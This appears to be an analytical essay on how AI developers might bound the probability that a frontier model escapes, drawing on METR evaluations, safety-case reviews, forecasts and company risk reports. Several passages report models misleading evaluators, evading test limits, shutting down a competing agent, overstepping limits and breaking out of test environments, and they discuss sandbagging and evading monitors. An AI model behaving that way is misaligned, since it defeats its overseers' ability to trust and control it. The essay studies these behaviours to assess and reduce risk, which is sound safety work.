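A nearly perfect score can't show a margin of safety because it is consistent with almost any level of ability above the hardest tasks. Suppose a model passes all five of METR's longest tasks, each about 16 hours long, on one attempt each. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 100-hour horizon would do this 37% of the time, one with a 1,000-hour horizon 85%, and one with a 10,000-hour horizon 98%. The result makes a horizon of a few hours unlikely but hardly separates 1,000 hours from 10,000. If escape became feasible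 between those two horizons, the developer couldn't tell from this result whether its model had reached that point.

Even complete failure on those tasks would be weak evidence. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 runs on the five longest. If the runs were independent and all 30 failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 9.5%. If runs of the same task always ended the same way, the 30 runs would count as only five, and the limit would be 45%.

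METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the longer scale rests on weaker evidence.

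A working week is about 40 hours, twice the 20-hour bound in METR's argument of November 2025 that rogue replication was very unlikely. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and exceeding the bound doesn't show that Astra could replicate and survive, but the earlier argument no longer covers the strongest models. To show a margin again, evaluators need tasks that are easier than escape but that frontier models still fail. Installing a model on an undefended machine is no longer such a task, but evading an active defender for a week might be. The defended networks that AISI is building are therefore more useful here than another set of long programming tasks.

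## The chance that the safety argument is itself mistaken

Suppose a developer has tested its model well, allowed for better scaffolds, and argued that the risk of an escape is one in 100,000, a hundred times below the limit. We can rely on that figure only if the argument is sound, and the developer may have made a mistake in it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised this problem for physicists' claims that particle accelerators almost certainly won't destroy the Earth. Someone who reads such a claim has to combine two possibilities:

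P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound),

where the bar means "given that". Say there is a 2% chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, and a 10% risk of escape if it does. The total is

0.00001 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2%, twice the limit. Almost all of this comes from the possible flaw. If more testing lowered the developer's own figure from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the total would still be 0.2%.

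To get the total risk below 0.1%, the developer has to lower the chance that the argument is flawed or the risk if it is. The developer's own figure stays at one in 100,000 throughout the table.

| Risk of escape if the argument is flawed | Largest chance of a flaw that keeps the total within 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | Any |

If an argument that puts a risk at one in 100,000 is flawed, the developer is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an argument for a more ordinary estimate could just as well mean the risk was overestimated. If an argument puts a risk at 10%, for example, the true risk could easily be lower.

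### Does this condemn every safety claim?

One objection is that this reasoning might seem to rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, because no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection and answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't help a developer making a claim about one particular model.

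Even if a safety argument is flawed, the risk can be tiny. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious mistake in the argument that GPT-2 can't escape. GPT-2's margin of safety is so large that, even with such a mistake, its risk of escape might be one in a million. The possible mistake would then add only one in five million (20% of one in a million) to the total risk.

The objection therefore holds for weak models, but the worry about flaws is justified for models near the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 can usually install a working copy on a weakly protected machine. If its developer wrongly argued that it couldn't get its weights out or keep a copy running, far fewer obstacles would remain than for GPT-2. Years of public use also provide evidence about GPT-2. For models in between, the answer depends on the margin of safety, and a developer that measures this margin with the same tests as the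 rest of its case may get both wrong.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could also be wrong. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is, and who would in that case accept the developer's figure, would still estimate the risk at about 0.02% in the example above. That is under the limit but 20 times what the developer claimed. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the dispute is about the numbers that go into it.

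### How often careful arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in an argument's theory, model and calculations. In an inability argument, the theory might be that an AI system needs certain abilities to escape. The model would be the set of test tasks that represents those abilities, and the calculations would be the statistics on the results. If a developer is 98% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the tasks given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the calculations, there is about a 4% chance of a flaw somewhere.

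Published science gives a rough idea of how common mistakes are. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is a lower bound on serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying, and many of these would not have changed a conclusion. Still, a 2% chance of a mistake doesn't look pessimistic for a long argument about a new technology.

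A safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put one risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, over a million times the risk it reported. The analysis did have a flaw, because the physicists had relied on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to check would find that their own planet had survived. The accelerator ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. The flaw was harmless, since they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year after correcting for it.

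The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were less fortunate. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman. The two cases show why the chance that a safety argument is flawed and the risk if it is need separate estimates.

### An outside review of a real safety case

At least one safety case for a frontier model has had a detailed outside review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't covertly cause severe harm. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which the developer builds a logical case, people search for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong), and any remaining doubts must be assessed and accepted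 openly.

The reviewers found gaps in the claim itself. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and hadn't made clear whether the "AI model" included its scaffold and tools. It also limited the claim to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as the threshold for severe harm.

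*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rates DeepMind's test results as moderate evidence that the model does badly at the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. The reviewers gave no probabilities, because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. They also didn't assess overall confidence, because too many doubts remained.

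If "sound" means free of serious gaps, the reviewers in effect put the chance of a flaw in this case close to 100%. The risk then depends almost entirely on the chance of harm if the case is flawed, which DeepMind hadn't estimated. The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to find faults, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They also considered it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. Because this was a single case, and about scheming rather than replication, we can't use it to estimate how often other safety cases fail.

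A developer could roughly estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by hiring two teams to review the safety argument independently. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws.

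### Putting a number on confidence

An engineer can state a claim and, separately, how confident she is in it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines", meaning better than 99.9%. An AI developer might similarly be 95% confident that the risk of escape is below 0.1%. That doesn't by itself justify believing that the overall risk is below 0.1%, because the overall risk includes the 5% chance that the developer is wrong. Even if the risk were zero when the developer was right, it would have to average less than 2% when the developer was wrong to keep the overall risk below 0.1% (5% × 2% = 0.1%).

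Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate such a figure for a small, hypothetical part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. In that part, the developer claims that it could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven separate judgements, such as whether a test of the emergency procedure was realistic. Multiplying illustrative confidence values for all seven, including 60%, 80% and 90%, gave 20% confidence in the claim. To reach 95%, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each judgement.

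By the same calculation, 99.9% confidence overall requires about 99.986% confidence in each of the seven judgements, a doubt of one in 7,000. This assumes that the judgements are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that they probably aren't, because the same team and budget may support several of them. When all the claims must be true, this dependence lowers the confidence needed in each, because the doubts overlap. But even if all seven would fail together, the developer would still need 99.9% confidence in each.

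This kind of calculation also penalises thoroughness, because a developer that writes down an extra assumption gets a lower score than one that leaves it unstated. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the results to compare arguments or find weak points, and say that the absolute values mean little. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view.

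Other methods avoid the problem by not estimating a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which count how many of the known doubts someone has resolved, such as six out of eight. The count is useful for tracking progress, but it can't support a claim that the risk is below 0.1%, because the two remaining doubts could be trivial or fatal to the argument.

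### The record of AI forecasts

Some premises of a safety case are forecasts, for example that no scaffold that makes escape feasible will appear during the deployment window. Experts' past forecasts about AI give some idea of how far to trust these premises. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

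More recent forecasts have also been too low. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on that page, 33% is five problems out of 15, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

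In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was already 3.1 hours in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

These surprises aren't independent, since rapid progress in language models caused most of them. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much of technology. In the 2022 tournament, they predicted that machines would capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many events they had thought unlikely didn't happen. So small probabilities are often right, but for AI progress they have tended to be too small, an error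 that would make an inability argument understate the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were. A developer therefore can't choose a panel with a good record of predicting benchmark results and assume that its estimate of a 0.1% risk will be accurate too.

### Why a second argument helps

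A developer can also reduce the chance of a fatal flaw by adding another argument that would hold if the main one failed. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any black holes the collider made would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, known physics suggested that they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that such black holes were harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, the kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed very dense stars long ago, but those stars still exist.

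In the example at the start, one argument with a 2% chance of a flaw left a total risk of 0.2%. Suppose the developer adds a second, equally reliable and independent argument. The chance that both are flawed is 0.04%, and if the risk is still 10% in that case, the total falls to about 0.005%.

If half of each argument's 2% chance of being flawed comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is just over 1%, and the total risk is slightly above 0.1%. The second argument therefore only halves the risk, whereas a completely independent one would have cut it about 40-fold. The risk if both arguments fail is probably also higher than 10%, because the developer's case would then contain no other reason to think the model is safe.

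The same is true of evidence. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a new result adds to an old one:

new confidence ÷ old confidence = P(new result | claim true, old result) ÷ P(new result | old result).

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its model lacks some ability, and a model without that ability always fails tests for it. If the developer repeats a test that it was already 99% sure the model would fail, another failure raises its confidence only to 81%. If it instead runs a very different test that it was 85% sure the model would fail, a failure raises its confidence to 94%.

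To argue that a model is unlikely to escape, a developer might combine tests of what the model can do with tests of what it tends to do. Both kinds of test can fail if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, so they are not fully independent. Evidence about the security of the network around the weights doesn't share this weakness, unless the developer measured that security by having the same model try to break out.

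## What developers claim now, and what other evidence can add

Frontier developers already combine several kinds of evidence, relying less than they used to on showing that a model couldn't escape and more on showing that it wouldn't try or that their safeguards would stop it. They publish their conclusions in words such as "low" or "sufficient", which readers have to interpret before they can compare them with a risk of one in a thousand.

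### What the companies say about escape

In its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic expected the ability to replicate in the real world to be one of three criteria for its next safety level, alongside catastrophic misuse and autonomous AI research. Anthropic has since dropped replication from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but still assesses it in the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers eight ways a misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) could cause a catastrophe. The fifth is self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation, and the sixth is a lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic's systems.

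This changes replication's role. A capability threshold ties a promised safeguard to a test result, so outsiders can see when the company is supposed to provide it. A pathway in a risk report is only one part of an overall judgement, which the company can revise without being required to by a particular test result.

That judgement has become less favourable. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment from February's "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. (In June, Anthropic had already used "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.)

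ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of how models behaved in tests. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of test environments, and shut down a competing agent. Anthropic had designed these tests to bring out bad behaviour. None of this was an attempt to escape, but the behaviour makes it harder to argue that the model wouldn't try.

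The change in wording indicates that the risk rose, but not by how much. It would fit a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, or from one in 200 to one in 20. The ratings also apply to catastrophes, and a model could escape without causing one, so even a numerical rating wouldn't give the probability of an escape.

OpenAI no longer delays a release because of replication. It still has a cybersecurity threshold, which covers many of the skills a model would need to break out, but not what the model does afterwards. In September 2026 the company called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A developer can't test the finished model before training it, so such a case has to rest on other evidence, such as forecasts from earlier models and the security of the computers used for training. OpenAI's November standard, that the combined protections should be sufficient, isn't a probability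 either.

Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks. But Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about scheming in general, and the company didn't use it to estimate the chance of an escape.

### What "low" could mean in numbers

Anthropic's August report breaks the risk into parts rather than only describing it in a single word. It separates misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from misalignment that it may have missed, and divides the second kind by whether it would affect the model's behaviour everywhere or only in particular contexts. The table simplifies this structure, and a reader's essay, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, works through it.

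| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already seen | Exists, but low expected harm | Likely |
| Unseen, severe and present everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unseen, severe and limited to some contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |

If such a model would cause a catastrophe unless safeguards prevented it, the middle row can fairly be read as putting the remaining risk on either side of one in a thousand. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 0.2% instead, the risk is 0.08%.

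For reversible harms, the report argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, and that Anthropic would probably catch one and could then respond. That argument is weaker for exfiltration, because a single success cannot be undone. The report treats irreversible harms separately and again concludes that safeguards would "likely" prevent a catastrophe. If "likely" means 90%, the chance that the model makes a serious attempt would have to be below 1% for the risk to stay below 0.1%.

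All of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. The lack of evidence of hidden misalignment is reassuring if that claim is true. Otherwise, Anthropic may have underestimated both how often a model is misaligned and how often it would get past the safeguards. The report lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

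Outsiders have checked the argument, though not in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

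### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had examined the question more directly in the spring. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used and supervised them. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The findings in the table come from the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

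| | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What could the agents do? | Software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. |
| Motive | Would they attempt harmful actions? | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits in order to finish. METR knew of no egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
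| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed? | Safeguards caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

A rogue deployment isn't exfiltration, because it runs on the company's own computers. But METR's conclusion is relevant to two of the three factors that determine the probability of a lasting escape: whether a model tries, whether it gets out, and whether it persists. The word "plausibly" in that conclusion is hard to reconcile with a chance below one in a thousand that a model tries to run without permission and succeeds. The finding about larger deployments supports a low probability of persistence, on which the replication experiments provided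 almost no data.

That support has limits. A company trying to shut down a rogue deployment inside its own systems owns every machine it runs on. Anyone trying to stop a copy on rented or hacked computers would have to find it first and then persuade somebody else to act. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the models it assessed predate Mythos 5 and Astra.

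The companies kept some control over the exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could redact private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it needs good relationships with the companies to do this work. The conclusions may still be right, but a sceptical reviewer has to trust METR's judgement about evidence she can't see.

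### Security around the weights

Good security can lower the chance that a model escapes, even if it is hiding capabilities. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a model that deliberately failed its tests as much as one that tried its best.

Anthropic (2026) records the protections it has planned and changed. In October 2024 it planned to give staff only temporary access to model weights, to require approval from more than one person, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025 it narrowed the scope of its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, not just those working for a state. An AI agent inside the company resembles an insider, so a developer could meet the narrower standard without any defence designed to stop a capable model.

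Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since delayed its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, partly to protect weights better. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The 18,000 fixes certainly made the systems safer, but they also show how many security issues there had been. If the search found 99% of the issues, about 180 remain, and if it found 90%, about 2,000 do. Most are probably minor, but a model needs only one useful chain of them. An attacker could also find the remaining issues with the AI tools that Anthropic used.

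Monitoring can lower the same factor, provided it catches an attempt before the weights are out.

### Whether the model would try

Evidence about how likely the model is to attempt self-replication or weight exfiltration could lower the risk estimate the most. A developer that could justify a 1% chance of an attempt, instead of assuming that the model will try, would cut the estimate a hundredfold.

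The case for a low figure is that nobody has seen a model plan an escape for the sake of its own long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. But a model could escape without that motive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this summer's break-ins by its models partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those faults might copy its weights to another server because its task would go faster there. Users might also ask a model to escape, and that risk depends on how reliably the model refuses.

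A developer could also try to measure a model's intentions from its internal activity, as in one of Anthropic's 2024 sketches, which concern models that may be able to sandbag. The developer would use interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, to find "features", patterns of activity that seem to match concepts such as deception or a harmful plan. If a feature of high concern became active during use, the developer would end the session and, where it had permission, investigate.

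To detect sandbagging, the testers would run each capability test in two versions. They would tell the model in one version that it is talking to a real person and nobody is watching, and in the other that this is a test before release. They would then adjust the model's features linked to truth so that it treats what they told it as true. A model that scores much higher in the unwatched version is probably sandbagging.

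The two-version test could lower an estimate that more failures on capability tests can't. In the earlier example, the developer couldn't get the probability that the model was hiding its ability below 1.2%. If the two-version test exposes a hiding model 90% of the time and finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.12%, just above the one-in-a-thousand limit. But the 90% figure needs evidence. The sketch proposes trying the methods on three models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Even if the methods succeeded on all three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, and a rate that low would reduce the estimate only to about 0.76%. The test would also miss a password-locked model, whose failures don't depend on whether it believes anyone is watching.

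Anthropic used hypothetical experimental results in its safety case sketches to see what an argument would need. It wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but it set no target and gave no probabilities. It considered none of the sketches fully successful.

### The operating record

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. No company has reported a model exfiltrating its own weights. But agents have repeatedly broken out of test environments in 2026, so only the later and harder part of an escape has no reported cases.

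A clean record grows too slowly to prove much by itself. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an engineer with no prior opinion would need about a thousand years without an incident to be 99.9% sure that the next year would also pass without one. Each new model starts a new record, except to the extent that its developer can show it behaves like the previous ones. Anthropic makes this argument for Mythos 5, noting that it trained its earlier models in similar ways and saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in them.

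A developer can collect data on attempts much faster than data on escapes. Suppose it leaves fake weights where its agents can find them, and no agent tries to copy them in three million sessions. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate of attempts is below one in a million sessions. But if the model runs 100 million similar sessions during the deployment window, that rate still allows up to 100 attempts. To show that there is at most a 1% chance of even one attempt in the window, the developer would need about 30 billion sessions without an attempt, and that result would still be misleading if the model recognised the fake weights as bait.

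The record is more useful when something goes wrong. If even one agent acts on a planted opportunity, the claim that the model wouldn't try is false, and the developer learns which safeguard to repair. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the company is slow to notice incidents, as OpenAI was in July.

### Combining the factors

The best argument for looking beyond capability tests is that evidence about propensity, security and persistence could plausibly support a 5% chance that the model tries to escape, a 10% chance that it then gets out, and a 20% chance that it then persists. Multiplied together, these give a risk of exactly 0.1%.

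But errors multiply too. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true product could be anywhere from 0.004% to 2.7%. If each factor is equally likely to be a third of its estimate, exactly right, or three times as high, and the errors are independent, the average is about 0.3%. To lower that average to 0.1%, the developer's central estimate would have to be about 0.03%.

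A threefold error isn't large for judgements like these, and the errors probably aren't independent. A model with strong covert capabilities would be better at hiding its intentions, getting past security and evading removal, so all three estimates would be too low. Developers can therefore use the evidence to show that one design is considerably safer than another, or that the risk is closer to 1% than 30%, but they can't yet use it to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk for a frontier model.

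### The dispute over numerical limits

Some people conclude that developers shouldn't use numerical limits at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* instead recommends that a company first decide how much risk it accepts, then work out what level of ability would make a model exceed that risk, and base most decisions on ability, which is easier to test.

For escape, a company might accept a 0.1% risk that the weights leave, and estimate a 2% chance that the model tries. It thinks a model like its current one would get past its present security 1% of the time if it tried, which gives a risk of 0.02%. A model that could reliably break into hardened systems would succeed 20% of the time, which gives 0.4%. The company would therefore have to improve its security before it has such a model. The estimates are rough, but they show where the threshold should be and why.

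The argument for starting from a numerical risk limit is that it makes motivated reasoning harder, because a company that hasn't said in advance what risk it will accept can always decide that its latest model is acceptable. A number also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across different risks. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a strict limit rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that numbers should inform decisions but not determine them, unless the estimates improve.

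Safety engineers often use a different criterion, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It requires a company to keep adding protections until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. For example, ALARP would require a cheap change that cut the risk of escape from 0.08% to 0.02%, even though the risk was already below a 0.1% limit. ALARP is also less dependent on accurate estimates, because it is easier to judge whether a protection is worth having than to calculate the total risk.

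Used alone, though, ALARP could permit a 5% risk of escape if nobody knew a practicable way to reduce it. The two criteria work well together. Nobody may operate above the limit, and anyone operating below it must keep reducing the risk, roughly as in British nuclear regulation. Feakins and colleagues also warn against hardening safety cases into rigid standards, and against "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. A developer would be practising paper safety if it adjusted its assumptions until the product came out at 0.09%.

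The law doesn't settle the dispute. The EU's AI Act requires measures for the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Both approaches depend heavily on how precisely a company describes what it will do.

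Companies have mostly been vague about how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, and companies typically described open research instead of safeguards.

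These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and the researchers took their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped to write. Some companies have since revised their policies. But the complaint about measurable conditions doesn't depend on the scoring, and it applies to ALARP as much as to numerical limits, because a regulator can't tell whether a company has done everything practicable if the company never says what it was trying to prevent.

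Even when a threshold has a measurable definition, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for automated research as a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

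### Cost, speed and competition

A company might not wait for the evidence it needs, even if it knows what that evidence is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. Showing a success rate below one in a million would take three million test runs, which would last 300 days on the assumptions used earlier, about seven times as long as that delay.

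Competition has also shaped the commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. It replaced this with a public list of safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as ambitious goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says it remains free to pause, and its delay this winter shows that it sometimes will. But it could also choose not to, so an outsider can't count a future pause as a safeguard when estimating the risk.

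Competition between developers also limits outside checks. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The same reason would apply to a detailed account of how a company protects its weights, which could also help an attacker. Companies are therefore least willing to publish the evidence most likely to lower the estimated chance of a model getting out.

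Amodei has said that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others kept to their standards. He wants laws that require risk assessments before training, independent tests, and access for evaluators similar to what employees have. Such access would let outside evaluators check the security evidence without publishing it. The access would also give regulators grounds to block a model when the developer's evidence fell short, so a company that waited for better evidence wouldn't fall behind a competitor that didn't.
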